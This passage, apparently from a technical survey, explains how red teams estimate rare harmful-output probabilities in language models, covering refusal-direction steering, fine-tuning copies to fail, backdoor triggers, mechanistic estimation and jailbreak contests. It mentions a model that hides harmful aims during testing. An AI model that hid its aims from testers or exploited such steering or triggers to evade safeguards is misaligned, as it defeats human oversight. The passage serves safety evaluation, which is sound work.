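Angell and colleagues build the proposal distribution from the model under test. They run the model on 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless instructions and average its internal activations over each set. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of that direction while the model writes makes it refuse less often, without any training.

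Two further adjustments keep the proposal close to the original model. One blends the steered and original models' probabilities at each token. The other uses the steered model to generate only the opening of the output and the original model to generate the rest. Tokens after the opening then have the same probability under the proposal and the original model, so only the opening affects the weight.

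Stronger steering produces more failures, but they are less typical of the original model, so their weights vary more. To choose the settings $\phi$, Angell and colleagues generate outputs under many random settings and then pick the $\phi$ that maximises

$$\sum_i w(y_i)\,J(y_i)\,\log q_\phi(y_i)$$

They looked for the proposal most likely to produce the failures they had already seen, counting each failure by its weight. This is a version of the cross-entropy method, a standard way to tune importance sampling. They tuned the proposal on a tenth of the StrongREJECT requests and then used it for all of them. A kind of failure that never appeared in those pilot samples had no influence on the proposal.

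The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, which used 10,000 per request. This comparison leaves out the work of choosing the proposal.

The reference values limit how much this comparison can prove. Angell and colleagues left out every request that produced no failures in 10,000 plain samples, which was about 26% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. The smallest remaining reference value, 1 in 10,000, comes from a single failure, and its 95% interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Leaving out the zeros also distorts the comparison by inflating the reference values for rare failures. A request with a true failure probability of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its reference value will be at least ten times too high.

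The comparison is therefore good evidence for failure probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and weak evidence below 1 in 10,000. Some published estimates are far smaller. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which is too small to check with any feasible number of plain samples.

The method also worked on harmless questions that might draw flattery or invented facts from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

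### Forecasting for unseen prompts

Estimates from importance sampling can replace the proxies that Jones and colleagues used in most of their forecasts. If $G(\tau)$ is the share of prompts with a failure probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-G(\tau)^n$$

Angell and colleagues tried this on their 7,725 rewritten requests, using 30% of them to forecast the worst of the other 70%. The forecasts were close at several thresholds. The researchers read $G$ directly from the test prompts, without fitting a line to the tail, so this version can't forecast a risk higher than the highest among those prompts.

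It was also an easy test. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and the random split divided each request's 25 rewrites between the two. The chance that all 25 rewrites of a request went to the deployment set is $0.7^{25}$, or about 1 in 7,500, so almost every "unseen" deployment prompt was a rewording of one in the evaluation set. A better test would keep all versions of a request in the same set.

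### Who can use the method

Steering requires access to the model's weights, so developers can use it on their own models, but outside testers usually can't use it on a closed one. Angell and colleagues suggest looking for proposal distributions that need only the model's token probabilities and the ability to write the start of its answer. A tester who sees only finished text can't compute the importance weights.

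For a model that reasons before it answers, the weight has to cover the reasoning as well as the answer, even if the judge reads only the answer. A conversation with several turns also needs a simulated user, and its weight is the product of the weights from each turn. Angell and colleagues give formulas for both cases but do not test them.

### Training a copy to fail

The cross-entropy step needs some failures to learn from, so it works poorly when failures are much rarer than 1 in 10,000. Iterative Unalignment, a method by Yang and colleagues, can start without any failures. It trains a copy of the model to fail more often and uses that copy as the proposal.

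Their starting point is a formula for the estimate's variance. Let $r$ be the share of the proposal's outputs that fail, and let $q_E$ be the proposal's distribution among failures only. Then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2}=\frac1N\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right],\qquad \chi^2=\sum_y q_E(y)\left(\frac{q^*(y)}{q_E(y)}-1\right)^2$$

The first term is event scarcity, which shrinks as the proposal fails more often. The second is weight dispersion, which is zero if the proposal makes every failing output more likely by the same factor. Training a model to fail usually reduces scarcity, but it can easily increase dispersion because the model may learn one way of failing and repeat it.

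When almost every output passes, the judge's verdicts provide almost no training signal. Yang and colleagues therefore train on a substitute signal, which they call a surrogate. If the event is that a certain word appears, the surrogate is that word's average log-probability across all positions, which is informative even when the word never appears.

For more complicated failures, they suggest basing the surrogate on something that the failure requires. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, the surrogate might give a high score to any delete command. Many of the resulting outputs would be harmless, but that only wastes samples. It is worse if the surrogate gives a low score to some real failures, because the proposal may then almost never produce them.

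To control dispersion, they subtract a penalty, or regularizer, that measures how far the copy's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's:

$$R(y)=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{u} q(u\mid y_{<\ell})\,\log\frac{q(u\mid y_{<\ell})}{p(u\mid y_{<\ell})}$$

Here $\ell$ runs over positions in the output, $u$ runs over the vocabulary, and $y_{<\ell}$ is the text so far. If the penalty is too weak, the copy settles on a few ways to fail and the estimates are far too low, but if it is too strong, the copy rarely fails. Training therefore strengthens the penalty when the weights in the current batch become too uneven and relaxes it when they are even enough.

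The largest contributions to $\chi^2$ come from failures that the proposal seldom draws, so a direct penalty on $\chi^2$, estimated from one batch, would be least reliable when the proposal is worst. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their own penalty does not guarantee coverage either, and that it can't recover failures that the surrogate misses.

### Results on events as rare as one in a billion

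The experiments covered 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). Most events required a given word to appear in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. The others required three words, or a score above a threshold on a simple profanity classifier.

Yang and colleagues chose the word events because they could check the answers. Confirming a probability of one in a billion to within 10% by counting would take about 100 billion outputs. But a model's token probabilities give the word's probability at each step, even when the model chooses another word, so every plain output helps to estimate the true value. The reference values for the rarest word events had standard errors of about 1%.

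For GPT-2 events with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million, 95% of estimates based on 128 samples from the trained proposal fell within a factor of about 15 of the truth, on average. Many of the comparisons with plain sampling are based on the number of samples needed to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten. For 50-token outputs and probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples, while plain sampling needed 92 million.

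Training is so expensive, however, that the method pays off only when failures are rare. The results for three words appearing in a given order show where it starts to pay:

| Words, in order | Probability | Plain samples needed | Samples needed after training | Plain cost ÷ method's cost, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| the, was, people | 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
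| a, the, king | 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| the, was, village | 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| the, was, connect | 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

For the most common sequence, the method used about 60 times as much compute as plain sampling. For single words with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, it reduced compute by a median factor of 5,670, even with training included.

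The gains were smaller when three words could appear in any order, because the proposal had to cover several ways of meeting the condition. Errors were also larger on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2. Versions of the method that only added a fixed vector to the model's activations or output scores did worse than versions that trained its weights.

These results are impressive, and the reference values are much better than those available for harmful answers. But the surrogate for a word is almost perfect, and there is no equally good surrogate for "gives real help with a weapon". In preliminary tests, the errors grew as the surrogate became a worse match for the event. Nobody has yet shown that the method can estimate one-in-a-billion failures of the kind a red team cares about.

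### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Suppose a model refuses a request for dangerous instructions almost every time. It gives them in ordinary prose with probability 0.000001 and as computer code with probability 0.000009, so the true failure probability is 0.00001.

A tester builds a proposal that gives the prose answer half the time and the code answer once in 100,000 draws. The support condition holds, and the proposal even gives code answers slightly more often than the original model does. If the proposal raises all prose answers by the same factor, the weights are

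$$w_{\text{prose}}=\frac{0.000001}{0.5}=0.000002,\qquad w_{\text{code}}=\frac{0.000009}{0.00001}=0.9$$

The chance that 1,000 samples contain no code answers is $0.99999^{1{,}000}\approx0.99$. In those runs, about 500 samples are prose failures with equal weights, and the tester reports 0.000001 ± 3%, which is a tenth of the true failure rate.

In nearly all the other runs, a single code answer adds $0.9/1{,}000=0.0009$ to the estimate, making it about 90 times too high. The estimator is still unbiased, as it was for the spike in the Monte Carlo example. But the proposal under-covers the code answers, meaning it gives them so little probability that a sample of this size will usually contain none.

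As with the rude replies in the harm example, finding 500 real failures makes the false error bar more convincing than finding none would.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proved a similar result for a system that fails when a normally distributed quantity is very high or very low. Suppose the system fails above 5 or below −4, and the tester samples from a normal distribution centred on 5. The low failures are much likelier than the high ones, but each sample has only about a $10^{-19}$ chance of being a low failure. The estimate will settle on the probability of the high failures alone, with an observed error that looks reasonable.

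Adapting the proposal during the run doesn't necessarily help. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes an example with three failure regions, where adaptive methods can easily overlook one and underestimate the total failure probability. Arief and colleagues make the same criticism of cross-entropy methods for black-box systems.

### How many samples are enough

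Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that a small relative error takes roughly

$$N\approx e^{D},\qquad D=\sum_y q^*(y)\,\log\frac{q^*(y)}{q(y)}$$

samples. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the proposal is from the ideal one. This rule of thumb works well when the log ratio is about the same for most failures.

In the prose-and-code example, $D$ is about 10.1 and $e^D$ is about 24,500. That many samples is too few, since they have only a 22% chance of including a code answer. The log ratio is 11.4 for code and −1.6 for prose, so its average, $D$, isn't representative of either.

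*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for the estimate to converge as problems get harder. The number of samples $N$ has to be large compared with $q^*(y)/q(y)$ for nearly all the failures the original model would produce. For code answers that ratio is 90,000, so the tester needs many times 90,000 samples. A standard error of 10% requires 8.1 million, only slightly fewer than the 10 million plain sampling would need.

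Beh and colleagues also prove that a proposal's failure rate is at least $e^{-D}$, so any proposal close to the ideal must fail often. But a proposal that fails often isn't necessarily close to the ideal. The one in the example fails half the time and is still very poor.

A tester would have to know what the model's failures look like and how likely each one is to use either result. Chatterjee and Diaconis admit that their formula has little practical use for this reason, and turn to checks that need only the sample.

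### Checks that use only the sample

The most common check is the estimated variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that for any chosen tolerance there is a number of samples by which this check will very probably have passed, whatever the model and the proposal. Some problems need far more samples than that, so a pass can't be proof of convergence. (The number in their proof is astronomically large, so the result is more about the principle than about any particular test.)

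Another popular check is the effective sample size of the weights:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It equals the number of samples when all the weights are the same, and falls toward 1 when a single weight dominates.

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a third check, the largest weight divided by the sum of the weights, averaged over repeated runs. They suggest requiring a value below about 0.01. The check performed much better than the estimated variance in their examples, but they also constructed a case where it fails because one point holds half of the target distribution's probability and the proposal rarely draws it.

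All of these checks would pass the misleading run. Suppose the proposal leaves the relative probabilities of acceptable outputs unchanged, so that each acceptable output has a weight of 2. A typical run with no code answers gives:

| Check | Result | Good value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 3% of the estimate | Small |
| Average of all weights | About 1 | 1 |
| Effective sample size, all outputs | About 500 of 1,000 | A large share |
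| Effective sample size, failures only | 500 of 500 | A large share |
| Largest weight ÷ sum of weights | 0.002 | Below 0.01 |

The effective sample size is perfect because the failures are all of one kind. Yang and colleagues use this quantity to adjust their training penalty, and they warn that it can stay high no matter how poorly the proposal covers failures that have not yet appeared. A high value is evidence only about the failures in the sample, though a low value is still a useful sign of trouble.

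A tester can get better evidence by building several proposals in different ways, for example by steering one copy, fine-tuning another and giving a third a harmful system prompt. If one readily produces code answers, its disagreement with the others will reveal the problem. But proposals that all come from the same examples of harmful behaviour may well miss the same failures.

### Mixing in the original model

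A tester can also draw some of the outputs from the original model. If the share is $\alpha$, the proposal becomes

$$q_\alpha(y)=\alpha\,p(y)+(1-\alpha)\,q(y)$$

which statisticians call a defensive mixture. Because $q_\alpha(y)$ is never less than $\alpha\,p(y)$, no weight can exceed $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the largest possible weight is 10.

This limits how much a bad proposal can increase the variance. The average of $w^2J$ under the mixture equals the average of $wJ$ under the original model, which is at most $\mu/\alpha$. For rare failures, the variance is therefore at most about $1/\alpha$ times that of plain sampling. With $\alpha=0.1$, even a bad proposal needs at most about ten times as many samples as plain sampling.

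It doesn't make the missing failures appear. In the prose-and-code example with $\alpha=0.1$, the chance of a code answer per draw is

$$0.1\times0.000009+0.9\times0.00001=0.0000099$$

so 1,000 samples will still miss it 99% of the time.

Capping the weights makes a valid upper confidence bound possible, for the same reason that capping the loss did. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to certify how rarely a system fails from a given set of starting states. For a language model, though, this bound is looser than one from plain sampling if the tester knows nothing else about the failures.

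Suppose the model has a hidden kind of failure with probability $m$, and only the original part of the mixture produces it. Each draw then shows it with probability $\alpha m$, and $N$ draws will miss it more than 5% of the time if $m$ is below about $3/(\alpha N)$. With 1,000 samples and $\alpha=0.1$, a valid 95% upper limit therefore can't be much below 0.03, which is ten times the limit from 1,000 outputs sampled directly from the model with no failures.

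The cap on an output's weight also depends on how the tester mixes the models. Angell and colleagues blend them at every token, which guarantees only that the weight of a $T$-token output is at most $\alpha^{-T}$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and 200 tokens, that cap exceeds $10^{60}$. Switching to the original model after ten tokens lowers the cap to 1,024. To get the $1/\alpha$ cap, the tester has to choose one model at the start and let it write the whole output.

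Lower limits are much easier to get. The estimate is unbiased and never negative, so it can be more than 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time. Dividing it by 20 therefore gives a valid 95% lower limit for any proposal that meets the support condition. In the prose-and-code example, the usual run gives a lower limit of 0.00000005. This is only 1/200 of the true rate, but the run still shows that the model fails, and 1,000 plain samples would be very unlikely to find a failure.

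### Upper limits that rely on the shape of the failure region

Setting a useful upper limit on the probability of rare failures requires some knowledge of where failures can occur. Arief and colleagues developed a method for setting such a limit when testing self-driving cars in simulation. By design, the method overestimates the set of dangerous situations, then uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of that larger set.

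The method assumes that each situation is a list of numbers, and that raising any of the numbers in a dangerous situation keeps it dangerous. For example, a car that crashes would also crash if it were going faster or the road were more slippery. Under this assumption, a situation must be safe if none of its numbers is higher than in a known safe situation. The method counts every other situation as dangerous, so it can't miss a failure.

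In the second stage, the tester searches the enlarged set for its most likely points and builds a proposal distribution with a component around each. This works because the simulated situations follow a known bell curve or a similar distribution without heavy tails. With high probability, the final estimate is either above the true failure probability or only slightly below it. If the classifier that learns the dangerous set is poor, this upper limit becomes looser but remains valid.

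Prompts and outputs don't have this structure. No one knows how to describe a text with numbers so that raising any of them always keeps a harmful text harmful. Without such an ordering, a classifier that learns which outputs are harmful can miss some, and the probability of the set it has learned is then no longer an upper limit.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that a proposal that misses the less likely kinds of failure is often good enough, though they do not offer an upper bound.

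We can see why by reversing the proposal in the prose-and-code example, so that it gives code answers half the time and prose answers once in a million draws. With 1,000 samples, 99.9% of runs will give an estimate of 0.000009 ± 3%, which is only 10% too low. But the true standard error is about three times the true value, because of the rare run that includes a prose answer. We would therefore reject a proposal that nearly always works well under the usual variance criterion.

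Bai and colleagues prove their result for failures whose probabilities fall off exponentially as they become more extreme, and for moderate numbers of samples. They recommend covering every important region where feasible, and they warn that their approach can underestimate the probability of failure. The approach also requires the proposal to cover the most likely kind of failure. An engineer can sometimes identify that kind by calculation from a model of the system, but a red team usually has to find it by testing.

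## Estimating what share of inputs triggers a failure

Better sampling of a model's outputs helps only with the prompts in the test. A model might answer nearly every prompt safely but fail every time on a few, so the tester needs to know what share of the prompt distribution those few make up.

Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave only after one exact sequence of three tokens, called a trigger. The vocabulary of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, has 50,257 tokens, so a uniformly random triple matches the trigger with probability

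$$\frac{1}{50{,}257^3}\approx 7.9\times10^{-15}$$

or about 8 in $10^{15}$. A service that received a billion random triples a day would wait about 350 years, on average, for the first match.

### How real prompts differ from random tokens

People don't choose tokens uniformly, so a trigger can be far more common or far rarer than the uniform figure of 8 in $10^{15}$. If the trigger is an ordinary phrase such as "as soon as", and one prompt in 10,000 contains it, its probability is about 13 billion times the uniform figure. If it is a piece of a Thai word followed by a bracket from a computer program and half of an English surname, its probability could be well below the uniform figure because ordinary users might never type it, although an attacker who has learned the trigger will type it every time.

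Real prompts also come in clusters. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that user prompts cover many topics, with a long tail of unusual ones, and that the prompts on which models fail tend to form several distinct groups. A tester who finds one group learns little about the others.

The prompts can also change over time. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its failure rate could be practically zero on prompts collected in 2026 and close to 100% in January 2032. An estimate of one in a trillion is therefore useful mainly as a warning that the model can fail.

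### An experiment with known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024) founded this line of work in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They studied a version of the problem in which they could check the answers. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and had each model always pick its most likely next token, so the same input always produces the same token. In place of a harmful answer, they chose a single target token and asked what share of inputs would make the model pick it next.

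The inputs came from eight formally specified distributions, such as random hexadecimal text, or tokens from Python code with a colon at the end. Each position draws its token independently from known probabilities, so the probability of a whole input is a simple product:

$$p(x)=\prod_i p_i(x_i)$$

Importance sampling needs this formula to compute its weights. The drawback is that most of the inputs are gibberish.

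To get reference values, Wu and Hilton ran $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs for each model and distribution, and chose targets with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. The rarest targets appeared only about four times, so the standard errors of their reference values are nearly half as large as the values themselves. Yang and colleagues also point out this weakness. Each method could then run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would have less than a 0.01% chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion token.

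### Searching for inputs that produce the target

Two of the four methods use importance sampling with a proposal distribution over inputs instead of outputs. They rely on the target token's logit, the score the model gives that token before picking the highest-scoring one. The gradient of this logit shows roughly how much it would rise if a different token were at a given position. A single backward pass gives these estimates for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

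Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts the token probabilities at each position separately:

1. Draw a batch of inputs, at first from the original distribution.
2. Use the gradients to score each token $v$ at each position $i$, and average the scores over recent batches to get $s_i(v)$.
3. Make the high-scoring tokens more likely by setting $q_i(v)\propto p_i(v)\,e^{s_i(v)/T}$. A smaller $T$ gives a stronger tilt.
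4. Repeat, then estimate the target's probability with the usual importance weights, $p(x)/q(x)$.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) changes one input a little at a time:

1. Start with an input from the original distribution.
2. Pick a position at random and propose a new token for it, favouring those that the gradient suggests will raise the target's logit $z_t(x)$.
3. Accept or reject the change by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, so that in the long run the inputs follow $q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{z_t(x)/T}$.
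4. Weight the inputs in the same way, which here also requires an estimate of the constant that makes the probabilities in $q$ add up to one.

ITGIS has the same weakness as VEGAS's separate histograms. If a model produces the target after "New York" and "Los Angeles", ITGIS will also sample "New Angeles" and "Los York". MHIS can keep the combinations that produce the target.

Neither method would help much with the three-token trigger if the model reacts only to the complete sequence. An input with two of the three tokens in place would score no better than one with none, so the gradients would not guide the search.

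### Extrapolating from internal activations

The other two methods run the model on ordinary random inputs and extrapolate from its internal activations or logits, so they don't need to find an input that produces the target.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simpler:

1. For each input, record how far the target's logit falls short of the winning token's.
2. Fit a bell curve to these shortfalls.
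3. Calculate how often the curve would give a shortfall of zero or less.

If the average shortfall is 12 and the standard deviation is 2, the target is six standard deviations away and the estimate is about one in a billion. With a standard deviation of 2.4, the estimate would be 290 times higher. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a part of the curve with no data.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes more use of each input:

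1. Run $n$ random inputs and record the activations from which the model computes its logits.
2. Rescale the activations so that their components are uncorrelated and equally spread out, which is called whitening.
3. Split each activation into a part along one direction linked to the target and a remainder.
4. Combine every first part with every remainder, and find the share of the $n^2$ combinations that would produce the target.

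With 65,536 inputs, this gives 4.3 billion combinations, as many as there were inputs in the reference sample. But the method treats the two parts as independent, and whitening only makes them uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that language models' activations include extreme outliers that can survive whitening, and that this mainly causes QLD to overestimate the probability of rare events.

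### Which method did best

Both importance-sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD, which beat GLD, and all four beat plain sampling. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

This ranking depends on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, their loss was

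$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate that is ten times too low and 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, which suits a safety test. The loss for an estimate of zero is infinite, and the input searches often returned zero for the rarest targets because they found no input that triggered them. Wu and Hilton therefore passed every method's estimates through the formula $a\hat p^{\,c}+b$, which turns a zero into $b$. They fitted the constants to other targets with known probabilities.

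Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would know those probabilities in a real test. The objection is serious because a search that finds nothing still gets credit for a reasonable guess, even though the guess comes from the calibration data.

They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also propose an estimator that applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of text. It fits a smooth distribution to the final activations of ordinary inputs, then moves in stages towards activations that would produce the target, using gradients of the fitted distribution to keep each step plausible. When the loss penalized errors in both directions about equally, the new estimator beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized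 underestimates much more, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate.

In theory, splitting is unbiased, but only for the fitted distribution it samples from. The resulting error could be large for a model with a three-token trigger. A sample of 65,536 ordinary inputs would almost certainly not contain the trigger, so the recorded activations would carry no information about how it affects the model. QLD and GLD have the same problem.

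Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, in *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, tried to make MHIS cheaper. Each step of MHIS requires a full pass forward and backward through the model, even if the algorithm then rejects the change. Their version works in two stages:

1. Pick a position and propose a new token, as before.
2. Apply a quick test based on the gradient, and drop the proposal if it looks poor.
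3. Run the model only on proposals that pass, and then accept or reject them by the Metropolis–Hastings rule.

This cut the running time on the one-layer model by 16.4%, with similar accuracy. On GPT-2, both the old and new versions gave estimates far from the reference values. Cao and colleagues suspect that 65,536 runs were too few for the chain to reach the rare inputs more than occasionally. If so, a 16% cut in running time won't help the GPT-2 estimates much.

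### Estimating without running the model

Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. The center's 2024 *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that testers need methods that don't depend on finding a bad input, because the worst failures may be too rare for any red team to find. A red team's method of writing prompts might still have a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing one that triggers a failure, and the model's weights determine that chance.

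One of the Center's worries is a model that hides harmful aims during testing. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use. A red team might never see this happen, but the model would still have a higher probability of causing a catastrophe than a harmless model would, and even a rough estimate of that probability could be enough to tell the two apart.

One can estimate a failure's probability without finding an input that triggers it. Suppose a model stores its trigger in scrambled form, as websites store passwords, and misbehaves only if a 47-bit scrambled version of the input matches the stored value. Reading the weights would not reveal the trigger, but someone who understood the mechanism could estimate that a random input has about a $2^{-47}$ chance of matching, or 7 in $10^{15}$.

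The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives another example. A catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Direct sampling would need about $10^{18}$ inputs to find this, whereas the three separate rates take only about three million. (Three million would give about one hit per condition, so a precise answer would take more.)

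The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. Suppose a trigger present in one input in a billion makes all three hold at once. Each condition's rate would rise by only 0.1%, and the standard error would shrink to that size only after about a trillion samples. But the probability of a catastrophe would be about $10^{-9}$, a billion times the estimate. The tester has to justify the independence assumption from an understanding of the network, because sampling can't establish it.

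The Center's first approach to this was to follow a whole distribution through the network:

1. Describe the inputs by a multivariate bell curve, meaning an average for each number and a correlation for each pair.
2. Work out what the first layer does to that distribution, and find the bell curve that fits the result best.
3. Repeat for each layer, treating the judge as a final part of the network.
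4. Read off the probability that the judge's verdict is a failure.

In 2024 the Alignment Research Center reported that such methods had not yet beaten importance sampling. It has since adopted a more specific goal of matching the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computation. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes its first successes, which were on mathematical problems without a trained network, including random logic puzzles.

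The main result so far, from May 2026, is for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made of plain layers of artificial neurons. The algorithm extends the bell-curve method by also tracking some cumulants, which are higher-order statistics that describe how the activations depart from a bell curve. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling needed for the same accuracy. It did even better on rare events. With about as much arithmetic as $N$ samples take, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%, and plain sampling is nearly useless for probabilities that small.

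These networks were untrained and had random weights. The proof in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers the average over random weights as the layers become very wide. Random weights keep the activations close to a bell curve, so a few extra statistics are enough. Training can make particular higher-order patterns important, and the Center expects that its algorithm would need guidance about which ones to track. The methods also break down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the Center to improve the algorithm.

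A trigger is the kind of pattern that training creates and random weights almost never contain, so these results don't yet show that the approach could find one. Even a successful version would give an estimate, not a strict bound. In the Center's illustration, an estimator's only explanation of a network predicts an average output of 0. The estimator checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. It should then count those 100 inputs and still assume 0 for all the rest. An estimate made this way will miss any trigger that the explanation leaves out.

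### Proofs that cover every input

Formal verification can provide a strict bound on the failure rate because it proves that a property holds for every input in a defined set. If a proof rules out failures on a set that makes up 99.9% of the prompt distribution, the failure rate is at most 0.1%.

The tester could test every input if the set were small enough. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 127 trillion three-token inputs. A computer that checked a million a second would finish those in four years, but it would need 200,000 years to check every four-token input.

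Verification programs avoid this by reasoning about many inputs at once. Take a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

$$\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)+\max(0,\,x_2-x_1)$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. This bound is valid but loose, because the two terms can't both be positive and the true maximum is 1. A program can find the exact maximum by treating $x_1\ge x_2$ and $x_1<x_2$ as separate cases. But 300 such terms could produce $2^{300}$ combinations of cases, so verifiers for larger networks have to use somewhat loose bounds, and the looseness tends to build up from layer to layer.

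Exact methods therefore work best on small networks, such as the collision predictor on which Webb and colleagues tested splitting. Looser methods can handle much larger ones. The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, has included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Entrants there typically try to prove that no tiny change to one given picture alters its label. For text, researchers have proved that swapping words for synonyms can't change the output of some small classifiers.

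These properties concern inputs close to one example and are easy to write as formulas. "Never gives real help with a weapon" has no agreed formula, and the set of prompts would have to include every way of asking. A developer could use a judge model as the definition, but the proof would then have to cover the judge too, and it would not rule out harmful answers that the judge misses. The Alignment Research Center has described its research as an attempt to combine formal verification with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. It hopes its estimators can handle larger networks by giving up the proof.

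### From single tokens to harmful answers

To use Wu and Hilton's methods on a chat model, a red team would need the exact probability of every prompt. It could calculate this for prompts that a language model wrote, but not for prompts from users.

The team would also have to replace the target token with a judge's verdict on a whole answer, and a yes-or-no verdict is a poor guide for this kind of search, as it is for splitting. Because chat models usually sample their outputs, the team would have to estimate the probability of rare outputs and rare inputs together.

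Model size is another obstacle. The input searches worked on models with one to four layers but gave poor estimates on GPT-2. Widely used chat models are far larger, and nobody has checked any of these estimators against known probabilities of harmful answers from such a model.

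## Adaptive red-team search and checks on what it misses

Red teams can't yet rely on these estimators for large chat models, so they also search for failures directly, using earlier results to choose the next prompts. This adaptive search can find failures that random prompts would almost never hit. But when it finds none, the $3/n$ rule doesn't apply, because its prompts are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. Even 10,000 of them may be variations on one ineffective attack.

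### What each kind of search rewards

The most direct approach is to train an attacker model by rewarding it for prompts that cause failures, as Perez and colleagues did. Because the reward is the average score, an attacker can score very well by repeating one reliable prompt. This is roughly how their attacker came to ask mostly about being invisible.

Such repetition can even be the best strategy. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that the fastest way to get a first failure is to keep testing the one situation where failure is most likely. An attacker rewarded only for success therefore has no reason to look for a second weakness.

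Evolutionary search also rewards variety. It keeps a grid of prompts, with one cell for each combination of features such as topic and writing style. At each step, a model rewrites a prompt from the grid, and the new version replaces the prompt in the matching cell if it scores higher. One successful prompt can't fill the grid, but the search varies prompts only in the ways its designers thought of. The prompts in every cell could still exploit the same weakness in different words.

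Investigator agents start from a description of a behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm, and look for realistic situations that bring it out. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* first trains a model to guess which prompt might have led to a given output. Reinforcement learning then rewards prompts that make the target behaviour likely, and a further step makes the prompts more diverse. An investigator can still settle on the situations where the behaviour is easiest to produce.

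### What success and failure prove

If a search finds a reproducible failure, the model can fail in that way. The search's success rate is much harder to interpret. Anthropic's Bloom, a tool that writes test scenarios automatically, reports an "elicitation rate", the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour being tested. That share depends on the scenarios Bloom writes, and users may encounter such scenarios far more or less often than they appear in Bloom's tests.

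A search that finds nothing sets no upper limit on the failure rate unless the tester knows how often the search would find a failure that exists. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) ran several automated searches on 12 combinations of model and harmful request. One search found nothing in 11 of them, although another succeeded in all 12.

Human searchers differ just as much. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes a public red-teaming contest in November 2026 in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models. About 2.8% of the attempts worked, but only 1,179 people had any success. Some of the others presumably sent only a few messages, but a company that had hired one of them could have reported a clean result on models that other contestants broke 157,308 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3%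 to 11.4% across models. These rates apply to contestants' attempts, not to ordinary users' messages.

### How much a failed search is worth

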